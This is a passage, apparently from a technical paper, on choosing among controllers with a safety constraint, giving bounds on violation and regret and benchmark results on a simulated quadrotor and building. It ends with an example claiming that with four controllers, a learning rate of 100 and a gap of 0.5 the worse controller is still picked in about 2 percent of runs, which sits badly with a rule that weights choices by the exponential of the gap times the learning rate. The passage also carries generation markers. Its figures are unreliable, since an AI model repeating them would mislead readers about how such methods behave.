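where the gap is the difference from the favourite's score and $\gamma_{\mathrm{lr}}$ is a learning rate. Total violation grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ times the square root of the regression method's total squared error. The regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/slack, where the slack is that of some strictly safe way of choosing controllers. In the violation total, cautious rounds cannot offset unsafe ones. On benchmarks for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, the violation was 6 to 9 times lower than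 with methods that allow such offsets.

This approach is better suited to controlling the temperature of a building, which may sometimes get a little too warm, than to flying a drone, which may crash, because the formula never gives a controller a probability of zero. With four controllers, a learning rate of 100 and a gap of 0.5, the agent still picks the worse controller in about 2 percent of runs, even if it has already learned that this controller is unsafe.
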